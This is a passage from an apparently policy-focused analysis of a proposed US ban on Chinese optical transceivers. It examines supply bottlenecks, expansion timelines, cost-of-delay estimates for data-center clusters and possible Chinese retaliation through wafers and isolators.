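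To build a module, a factory mounts tiny laser and photodetector chips and aligns them with lenses or fibers. A very small misalignment can lose much of the light. The factory then tests that every lane carries data reliably, including when the module is hot. The test equipment is expensive, so a company with plenty of assembly machines may still ship few modules if it cannot test them fast enough.

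Small differences in manufacturing skill have large effects on output. An 800G module usually has eight lanes, and all of them must work. If a factory makes each lane correctly 99 percent of the time, about 92 percent of its modules will pass. At 97 percent, only about 78 percent will. Factories can repair some failed modules, but a new one could still waste many scarce lasers and chips while its engineers learned the process.

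Counterpoint compares Innolight's role to that of Foxconn, the Taiwanese company that assembles iPhones. It says that besides cheap labor, Innolight has an advantage in managing heat, aligning parts and producing a high proportion of working 1.6T modules. A competitor could buy similar machines fairly quickly but would need time to match those results.

A new supplier must also pass qualification, the checks a buyer carries out before it accepts a module. Innolight's interim report describes two stages. The customer first certifies the supplier, which includes inspecting its site, and then approves each product. Coherent already sells to large cloud companies, so it could skip much of the first stage.

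Buyers probably would not have to redesign their networks to replace Chinese modules. Manufacturers have agreed on common shapes and connections for plug-in modules, so one company's 800G module can usually fit a slot that held another's. Cignal AI says hyperscalers cannot switch suppliers easily, but considers the lack of manufacturing capacity outside China a much bigger problem.

Hyperscalers are already expanding from the usual two or three suppliers to between five and seven because of the existing shortage, according to LightCounting research described in IEEE ComSoc's *Impact of optical component shortages & bottlenecks explained + Hyperscaler’s CAPEX* (2026). Some of the work of qualifying new suppliers may therefore be finished before a ban takes effect. That work will help only if the new suppliers have modules to sell, and some of them may be Chinese.

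Buyers have shown little sign of leaving Innolight. The US share of its revenue rose from 57.3 percent in 2025 to 61.7 percent in the first quarter of 2026. In the draft prospectus that DealStreetAsia described, the company said it had seen no material cancellations, reductions or delays in orders since the Pentagon put it on the 1260H list in June. That statement covers only several weeks, and the listing did not stop commercial customers from buying. Still, it suggests that customers either saw no need to change supplier or had no alternative.

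### Where the lasers come from

An unnamed vendor told Fierce Network that a ban on components would be much more disruptive than one on finished modules "because most lasers come through China". Cignal AI says most high-end lasers are made outside China.

The available figures support Cignal AI's view. Fast modules use either continuous-wave lasers, which need a separate silicon chip to encode the data, or electro-absorption modulated lasers (EMLs), which produce the light and encode the data on one chip. TrendForce estimates that Lumentum, Broadcom and Mitsubishi Electric hold about 72 percent of the EML market, according to Semiconductor Today's *AI data-center expansion to drive monthly capacity of EML and CW-DFB lasers*. Broadcom, Japan's Sumitomo Electric, Coherent and the Taiwanese suppliers LandMark and LuxNet have about 74 percent of the capacity for continuous-wave lasers.

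The vendor's statement is probably wrong about who makes the lasers in the fastest modules. The vendor may have meant that lasers pass through China on their way to American data centers, which would be true of a large share of them, because Chinese factories put many American and Japanese lasers into modules. The vendor may also have been thinking of cheaper lasers for slower modules.

If officials include parts in the ban, a rule against any laser packaged in a Chinese factory would affect far more of the supply than a rule against laser chips from Chinese companies, which would affect a minority of it.

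### Whether lasers or assembly would limit output

Cignal AI also disagrees with LightCounting about the main bottleneck. According to IEEE ComSoc's account of LightCounting's August research, the bottleneck is a severe shortage of indium phosphide lasers, including EMLs, and demand for high-speed optics exceeds supply by about 30 percent. TechInsights' *AI Datacenter Networking Vendor Spotlight* (2026) reports that Lumentum's laser capacity fell about 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Lumentum had to ration its output among its most important customers. Coherent's idle assembly capacity also suggests that lasers are the present limit.

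These accounts are easier to reconcile if we separate the present shortage from the one a ban would cause. A laser shortage can currently limit the whole industry, including Innolight. A ban would stop American buyers from using some of the Chinese assembly lines that turn Lumentum's and Mitsubishi's lasers into modules, but it would not close the laser factories. Lumentum could sell the same lasers to another module maker, which would need the machines and trained workers to use them. Cignal AI is therefore probably right that assembly would become a tighter limit than lasers after a broad ban.

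Other manufacturers would not get all of those lasers, because Innolight would still want them for any approved models it could keep selling in the United States and for customers elsewhere. Innolight has also secured important materials through multiyear agreements. In the first months after a ban, a company such as AOI or Coherent could be short of both lasers and assembly capacity.

The laser shortage may ease sooner. TrendForce expected manufacturers to double their combined monthly capacity for EMLs and continuous-wave lasers to about 50.7 million in 2026. Module makers can also use fewer lasers by choosing silicon photonics, the design with a separate encoding chip, because one continuous-wave laser can supply several lanes. Nearly all 1.6T modules already use silicon photonics, according to Cignal AI. Some vendors are moving another type of module from EMLs to silicon photonics, according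 to the listing for Cignal AI's *3Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways*.

### Dependence in both directions

Innolight and its Chinese competitors cannot make their fastest modules without American DSPs and American and Japanese lasers. Innolight's interim report says that optical and electrical chips usually account for more than half the material cost of a mainstream high-speed module, and that suppliers of the faster chips are mainly overseas.

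The US government could in theory use this dependence against Innolight by restricting exports of American DSPs. That could hurt the company more than an import ban, because it would affect modules for customers in every country. But it would also cut the supply of approved modules that American data centers were still buying, and Broadcom and Marvell would lose sales. Cignal AI's view that the United States has limited leverage is reasonable if American officials are unwilling to accept those consequences.

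Innolight could also try to use fewer DSPs. In a design called linear pluggable optics, the module has no DSP, and the chip in the switch or server cleans up the signal instead. IEEE ComSoc's article says the design can halve a module's power consumption but requires more capable chips in the host equipment. Innolight already sells 800G modules of this type. The same design could help AOI, which has struggled to get enough DSPs.

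Manufacturers outside China depend on Chinese suppliers for less prominent parts. Cignal AI lists packaging, substrates and passive components, which guide or filter light without using power. One passive component is the optical isolator, which stops light from reflecting back into the laser. Cignal AI warns that China's rare-earth controls could cut off access to isolators and disrupt production of indium phosphide lasers. A new module factory in Texas or Malaysia could therefore have to stop work for lack of a small Chinese part, even if it had modern machines and American lasers.

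Plans to expand indium phosphide supplies only partly address this. AXT, a California company, intends to double its output by the end of 2027, according to TrendForce. But AXT makes its wafers in China and needs Chinese permission to export them. If Beijing retaliated, American laser makers could lose access to much of the extra supply.

### How long expansion would take

The published estimates differ partly because they describe different tasks.

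Counterpoint concludes that Western companies lack the cleanrooms, automated packaging equipment and yields to take over Innolight's and Eoptolink's volume within 12 to 24 months, but doesn't say how much longer they would need. Cignal AI says only that it would take Fabrinet "years" to replace Innolight, Eoptolink and HG Genuine.

The networking vendors' estimate of two to three years was for a rushed start to production in the United States. They told Fierce Network that moving the entire supply chain there could take five to ten years. Cloud executives reportedly also mentioned a decade to White House officials, and may have been describing the same task.

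If the FCC published a ban in December 2026, a rushed American operation would start producing between late 2028 and late 2029, though it might not yet produce enough to replace Innolight. A full domestic supply chain would take until between 2031 and 2036.

A company could increase production faster by expanding existing plants in Southeast Asia, which already has skilled workers and parts suppliers. The vendors' longer estimates therefore matter more if officials list all foreign-made transceivers. If the rule covers only Chinese companies, American brands could meet much of the demand with transceivers made in Thailand or Malaysia, although they would still depend on foreign factories.

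If a rule covered only modules made in China, Innolight might be the quickest to replace its own Chinese-made modules, because it already has a factory in Thailand. Counterpoint says Chinese manufacturers often assemble and test modules for American customers in Southeast Asia. The Thai business news site Bangkokbiznews (2026) reports an expansion in Thailand involving 20,000 jobs. Such a rule would cause less of a shortage than a broader ban but would do little to reduce reliance on Chinese companies.

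If officials barred Innolight's modules wherever it made them, the company might consider selling or sharing its Thai operations. Counterpoint mentions restructuring and joint ventures as possible responses to a ban based on ownership. A buyer would get a working factory and trained staff without spending years developing its own. American officials would still have to decide whether the business was independent of Innolight, and Beijing might try to stop the sale.

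### New capacity outside China

American companies and the US government have committed money to optical manufacturing in 2026, though most of the announced projects are for lasers or their materials. Hsiao's *Nvidia highlights role of optical networking as Coherent breaks ground* (2026) reports that Coherent began expanding its plant in Sherman, Texas, in June with public and private funding. TrendForce expects the project to quadruple capacity once fully operating. Cignal AI's *1Q26 Vendor Reports and Key Takeaways* (2026) gives 2028 as the date for Coherent to quadruple its indium phosphide capacity.

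Public funding is small. Coherent signed a letter of intent with the Commerce Department for up to $50 million under the CHIPS Act, according to Electronics360's *FCC seeks to ban Chinese optical transceivers* (2026). The award is not final, and AOI spent more than 11 times that amount on capital investment in the second quarter. The money would also fund indium phosphide chip production, not the module assembly lines that a ban would make scarce.

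Nvidia has offered much more. Earlier in 2026 it said it would invest $2 billion each in Coherent and Lumentum for research and development, according to Morningstar's *These 6 stocks could be major winners of an upcoming optics 'supercycle'*. TrendForce describes a long-term agreement of the same size behind Coherent's expansion, and this agreement may be part of the same deal. Nvidia's support should make the companies more confident about building factories, but Nvidia will probably also want a large share of what they produce, which could leave less for cloud companies that use other processors.

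Nokia is also opening indium phosphide plants in San Jose, California, and Chandler, Arizona, according to a note listed by Cignal AI. The plants may do little to replace Innolight's main products, because Nokia is strongest in modules for long-distance links.

In an even larger deal, the American chipmaker Marvell has proposed buying Lumentum for $115 billion. *Why Marvell's Lumentum deal could send more AI optics orders to Taiwan* (Han, 2026) reports that the companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2028. It would combine Marvell's DSPs and module designs with Lumentum's lasers and factories, and industry sources expect it to bring Taiwanese component makers more orders. The change of ownership wouldn't add capacity by itself, but it could give Marvell a reason to favor its own modules over those of Chinese customers that buy its DSPs.

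There is less news about assembly. Lee (2026), in *FICG eyes 4x optical communications capacity by 2027*, reports that the Taiwanese electronics group FICG is expanding optical production in Malaysia and China and aims to quadruple its capacity. FICG estimates that demand is three to four times current supply, a much larger shortage than LightCounting's 30 percent. FICG has an interest in a high estimate because it is promoting an expansion, and its estimate may cover only its own customers. Whether all its new capacity could serve American buyers would depend on how the FCC treated modules from its Chinese plants.

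AOI and Fabrinet have the plans most directly useful for replacing Chinese modules. In a May note, Cignal AI called AOI's target of a 17-fold increase the following year "unbelievable". Even if all of AOI's data center revenue grew that much from its first-quarter level, it would reach about $1.4 billion a quarter, less than Innolight was already earning from US hyperscalers.

Fabrinet's planned expansion looks more promising. It would add capacity for more than $8 billion of revenue a year, while Innolight's sales to US hyperscalers were running at about $6.4 billion a year in the first quarter. But Fabrinet also makes other products, and existing customers such as Nvidia will probably take much of the extra capacity as their needs grow. Fabrinet would also have to find enough workers, parts and test equipment to use the new space.

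Innolight is also expanding. It raised about $6.7 billion after costs in its Hong Kong listing on July 30, according to Bamboo Works' *IPO fundraising leader Zhongji Innolight stumbles in trading debut*. The company planned to spend 30 percent of the proceeds on more capacity for high-speed modules, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Innolight Seeks USD8 Billion in Hong Kong’s Largest Listing*. That would be about $2 billion, as much as Nvidia is investing in Coherent, for the kind of production that other suppliers most lack.

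Co-packaged optics could eventually reduce the need for Innolight's plug-in modules. Cignal AI expects only modest use in 2026 but forecasts tens of millions of ports a year by 2030. Even then, the market for plug-in modules would remain very large, since manufacturers shipped almost 20 million of them at 400G or faster in the first quarter of 2026 alone. American and Taiwanese companies, including Nvidia, Broadcom and TSMC, are leading the development of co-packaged optics. They may find it easier to win the co-packaged market from the start than to take over assembly of plug-in modules.

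## What a ban would cost and how long it would delay data centers

If other suppliers need years to replace Chinese modules, a ban would raise the cost of American data centers, delay them, or both. Published predictions range from higher module prices to a complete halt in construction. Nobody making these predictions has shown a calculation, and the most alarming ones apply to a much broader ban than the one in the reported draft.

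### The predictions compared

Analysts at the market research firm Dell'Oro Group gave some of the mildest forecasts. In August, Jimmy Yu said any disruption would sharply raise transceiver prices across the industry, according to Fierce Network's *Ban on data center transceiver imports would be 'terrible,' analysts say*. His colleague Sameh Boujelbene said in the September article that restrictions could slow construction while vendors raised production and customers tested new modules.

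The table runs from the strongest prediction to the mildest.

| Forecaster | Prediction | Ban assumed | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First vendor in Fierce Network | "Virtually nothing" built in the US | Apparently all foreign-made modules | Sells networking equipment |
| John Miller, ITI | Construction could grind to a halt | Not stated | Represents technology companies |
| Counterpoint Research | New clusters late by "multiple quarters", higher costs | Blanket ban on new Chinese supply | Sells market research |
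| Cignal AI | Slower construction, higher prices, longer waits for modules | New Chinese modules, definition unclear | Sells market research |
| Dell'Oro analysts | Slower construction, sharply higher prices | Chinese-made modules | Sells market research |
| Second vendor in Fierce Network | Slower construction or higher prices | Not stated | Sells networking equipment |

Both predictions of a halt come from people whose companies or members would lose from a ban. That alone is a poor reason to dismiss the predictions, because these people may also know more than outsiders about how many modules their companies have on order. A better reason is that the first vendor made a much weaker prediction at the end of the same interview with Fierce Network, saying that the measures "would slow down for sure" the hyperscalers' construction.

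The market shares also suggest that a ban wouldn't completely halt construction. Chinese companies ship about two-thirds of the world's modules. If American buyers depend on them to the same degree, and lost all their Chinese modules without replacing any, they would still have about a third of their usual supply. That shortage would be severe, but the reported draft would cause a smaller one, because models the FCC had already approved would apparently stay on sale.

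The research firms have less at stake in the decision, though some of their customers have more. Their forecasts also have weaknesses. Yu specializes in networks outside data centers, and he described the tight supply of transceivers as "my understanding". Boujelbene said it was not yet clear whether suppliers outside China had enough capacity. Cignal AI did not estimate how much construction would slow. Only Counterpoint Research gave a rough estimate of the delay's length, so its forecast is the easiest to test.

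### How large a shortage would cause a delay of several quarters

Suppose a builder normally receives a cluster's modules in equal monthly deliveries over a year. If deliveries fall by a quarter, the last modules arrive after 16 months, four months late. The delay is six months if deliveries fall by a third, and two years if they fall by two-thirds, as in the extreme case above.

For a delay of the "multiple quarters" Counterpoint estimates, a builder would therefore have to lose about a third of its deliveries for more than a year. A broad ban could plausibly cause that loss, because other suppliers would need a long time to expand. The loss is less likely if builders can keep buying approved 800G modules. A ban that started at 3.2T would cause almost no direct delay before 2028.

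The calculation leaves out some ways to reduce the delay. Other suppliers would expand during the year, and a builder could start using part of a cluster before the rest was ready. If deliveries fell by a third, the last processors would start running six months late, but the average delay would be about three months. A company training one very large model might still have to wait for nearly the whole cluster.

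### Higher prices and idle chips in one cluster

A simple example helps to compare the cost of delay with the cost of more expensive modules. It uses the 100,000-processor cluster from earlier and these assumptions:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Modules per processor | 6 | Rough estimate for three layers of switches with fiber on every link; copper links would reduce it |
| Price per module | $1,000 | Assumption, deliberately high |
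| Equipment cost per processor | $50,000 | Assumption; covers the processor, server and network, but not the building |
| Useful life of the equipment | 5 years | Assumption; the equipment loses the same value every quarter |
| Increase in module prices | 25 percent | The premium that manufacturers expect for American production, according to the first Fierce Network vendor |

The module price in the example is probably higher than the average buyer pays. Cignal AI counted $7.7 billion in sales of data center optics and almost 20 million modules of 400G or faster in the first quarter of 2026. That works out to about $390 per module, and the average for these modules would be lower still because the sales figure also includes slower products. But the newest modules cost more than the average, and assuming a high price makes the example less likely to overstate the importance of delay.

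At $1,000 each, the cluster's 600,000 modules cost $600 million, or 12 percent of the $5 billion spent on equipment. A 25 percent price rise adds $150 million. If the whole cluster sits idle for three months, the equipment loses one-twentieth of its value, or $250 million.

| Outcome | Modules at $1,000 | Modules at $400 |
|---|---|---|
| Module prices rise 25 percent | $150 million | $60 million |
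| Whole cluster idle for one quarter | $250 million | $250 million |
| One-tenth of cluster idle for one quarter | $25 million | $25 million |

If the whole cluster has to wait, delay costs more than a 25 percent rise in module prices. Counterpoint's forecast implies a wait of at least two quarters, which would cost $500 million, more than three times as much as the price rise even at $1,000 per module. But a shortage that idled only a tenth of the processors for a quarter would cost less than the price rise. For a one-quarter shortage to cost more, about 60 percent of the cluster would have to stand idle at $1,000 per module, or 24 percent at $400.

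The processors' loss of value is a conservative measure of what delay costs, because a company buys processors to earn more than it paid for them. If the owner could rent out each processor for $3 an hour, which is also an assumption, leaving the whole cluster idle for three months would lose about $650 million in income, minus the savings on electricity and other running costs. Delay would then cost more than the price rise if about a quarter of the cluster stood idle for that long.

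The example also assumes that the company already owns the chips, as Miller said many cloud companies do. A company with enough warning could postpone its chip order and avoid paying for equipment it couldn't use, although it would still lose income. A sudden ban would therefore cost more than one announced two years ahead, even if both removed the same number of modules.

The vendor's 25 percent figure is only a guide, because it describes the extra cost of manufacturing in the United States. Prices could rise much further in a shortage. A processor sits idle without its six modules, and it loses $2,500 in value each quarter, so a builder could pay about $400 extra for each module and still do better than waiting a quarter. If the builder counted lost rental income instead, it could pay about $1,000 extra for each module, or double the original price.

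The largest hyperscalers could outbid smaller companies for modules, so they would probably pay higher prices while the smaller companies faced delays. Looking only at the hyperscalers' spending could therefore suggest that a ban had just raised costs, even if smaller competitors had chips sitting idle.

### Power, memory and local opposition

Amazon recently raised its 2026 capital spending forecast by $20 billion because of higher memory prices, Fierce Network reported. By comparison, a 25 percent rise in the price of data center optics would cost buyers worldwide about $7.7 billion a year at early 2026 sales levels. Higher optical module prices are therefore unlikely to stop the largest companies from building data centers, though a physical shortage could.

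A module shortage delays a data center only if the modules arrive after everything else is ready. Suppose a site is due to open in June but won't have enough electricity until September. If the modules arrive by September, the shortage adds no delay. If they arrive in December, six months late, it adds three months. Forecasts that assume every late module delays a data center exaggerate the effect wherever builders are already waiting for power.

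A hyperscaler could partly adjust to a module shortage by moving modules meant for a site without power to one that has it, but a company with a single large site could not. But scarce power can also make a shortage more harmful, because a site with a working grid connection is more valuable when others lack one, and leaving it idle for lack of modules wastes more.

Public opposition over energy costs and water use is more likely to delay projects that companies have not yet started. At Microsoft, a shortage in 2027 would mainly affect the 35 sites already under construction, which will need modules soonest. Many of its 134 planned sites may not need any until other suppliers have had time to expand, and some may never open because of local resistance or a lack of power.

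Miller's warning is most convincing for buildings that are nearly finished. The company already has its chips, so a shortage of memory for new processors can't delay the project, and the building may already have power. Modules could then be the last missing part. Only some of the sites under construction are this far along.

### CCIA's estimate for other products

In September, CCIA (2026) estimated that the FCC's 2026 listings and related rules could cost American businesses $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency also adopted its proposed rules. The trade group said the FCC's own estimate, $489 million, was much too low.

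The CCIA total does not include a transceiver ban. *A Tailored Approach to Meet National Security Objectives* (Disruptive Competition Project, 2026), a post on CCIA's policy blog, lists the product categories in the total as routers, power inverters, drones and their components, and robots. The post mentions data centers and networking equipment only as examples of what companies need from global supply chains.

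CCIA has an interest in a high estimate. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, wrote the study, and CCIA released the results on the day it filed comments asking the FCC for narrower rules. Outsiders can't easily check the method, because CCIA has put the full text behind a password. Its public summaries don't explain how it calculated the cost of changing suppliers or how many companies it expected to do so.

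The summaries also don't specify which definition of a power inverter the study used. If it used the broad July version, which the FCC narrowed less than three weeks before CCIA published, its total is too high.

Most of the gap between CCIA's $5.3 billion estimate and the FCC's $489 million comes from a difference in scope. The FCC estimated the cost of its July order, FCC 26-50, while CCIA also counted the listings. CCIA's *The Supply Chain Costs of the FCC’s 2026 Covered List Regime* attributes about $4.4 billion of its total to the rules on where products are made. The other measures already adopted account for the remaining $0.9 billion, less than twice the FCC's figure for its July order.

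The FCC's estimate is even less useful for transceivers. It consists of up to $300 million in one-time costs and up to $40 million a year for five years, with later costs slightly discounted. Nearly all of this is the cost of showing FCC identification numbers in online shopping listings. The FCC assumed that 1,500 online marketplaces would each spend about $191,000 on their systems, and that about 426,000 sellers would each update ten listings a year, taking ten minutes per listing.

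The FCC gave no separate figure for replacing components from companies on the Covered List because it expected few manufacturers to have to replace any. It based this on the fact that none of the main transceiver makers it listed, including Innolight, was on the Covered List. That reasoning would no longer hold if officials added Innolight, and the FCC would then need a new estimate for the component rule as well as one for the ban.

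The FCC's estimate of benefits is also weak. It said the July rules could be worth more than $1 billion a year, reasoning that preventing just one percent of malicious cyber activity would save hundreds of millions of dollars, but it did not show that the rules would prevent that much. Supporters of a transceiver ban would also struggle to show its benefits, since nobody can say how likely a mass failure of Chinese modules is.

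Supporters of a China-only ban could cite the estimate in CCIA's study that barring production in adversary countries but not friendly ones would cut costs by $4.3 billion. If almost all of that saving comes from the $4.4 billion attributed to place of production, a narrower rule for those products would cost very little.

But the result would not apply to transceivers. A company that can't import a foreign-made router under the current rules could save money if the FCC let it buy one from Taiwan. With transceivers, factories run by companies from friendly countries are already struggling to meet demand, so even if buyers were allowed to use them, they couldn't get enough modules. A China-only ban would still be much cheaper than one on all foreign-made transceivers, but buyers would have to compete for the remaining supply.

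### What Chinese retaliation could add

The cost estimates so far assume that China does not respond. After the August report, the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China would "take all necessary measures" against any action that caused "material harm to its interests", as quoted by Cignal AI. In the November 11 story on AsiaOne, the embassy accused the United States of "overstretching the concept of national security" and promised to protect Chinese companies' rights and interests. Neither statement named a product that China might withhold.

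Governments often make such statements without acting on them, but China is more able to act than it was a few years ago. *Chained to China* (2025), a report by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, concludes that Beijing's methods of economic coercion have developed quickly. The commission expects China to make more use of its control over important supplies, which could impose "significant short-term costs" on the United States. It distinguishes between targeted controls and larger embargoes, and the two would affect Chinese module makers very differently.

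If China stopped all exports of indium phosphide, it would hurt Innolight as well as its American competitors, because Innolight also depends on lasers made from the material. China would gain more by favoring some customers over others when it grants export licenses. It could keep supplying a laser maker that sold to Innolight while delaying licenses for one that supplied only American module makers. It could also slow approvals without announcing retaliation, which would make it harder for the US to respond.

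China also refines about 70 percent of the world's indium, according to Fusion Worldwide, a parts distributor that could benefit if worried customers stocked up. The metal is probably a less serious weakness than the finished wafers. Lasers use very little indium compared with display screens, so laser makers could outbid other buyers for metal from Japan or South Korea. They could not replace a wafer supplier as quickly, because even small defects in the crystal can ruin a laser.

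Optical isolators, which keep reflections out of the laser, are another possible target. Light from the laser passes through a polarizing filter, and a crystal in a magnetic field then turns its polarization, the direction in which the waves vibrate, by 45 degrees. The crystal turns any reflected light another 45 degrees in the same direction, so its polarization is at a right angle to the filter's and the filter blocks it.

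The crystals in isolators usually contain rare-earth elements, so China's export controls threaten the supply. A manufacturer without isolators could not ship modules designed around them, and six missing modules could leave a $50,000 processor without a connection. Stockpiling isolators would cost American manufacturers little compared with the losses a shortage could cause.

China could also stop exporting finished modules to the United States. This would cause a worse shortage than the draft ban, because American companies would also lose the approved 800G models that the ban would let them keep buying. Beijing would probably try other measures first, given the cost to Innolight and Eoptolink.

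If China retaliated by withholding wafers or isolators, even a narrow ban would be expensive from the start, and most of the harm would come from the retaliation. A rule that started at 3.2T would have almost no direct cost before 2028, but China could respond on the day the FCC published it. The resulting shortage would affect the 800G and 1.6T modules that American companies make now, none of which the ban would cover.

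However, China would have less reason to respond to such a rule, because its embassy's August warning was about material harm and Innolight would suffer little at first. Beijing might prefer to wait and use the threat in trade talks. A ban that took 1.6T modules off the market in 2027 would give China a much stronger motive to respond, and would leave American manufacturers short of Chinese parts just when they were trying to replace Chinese modules.
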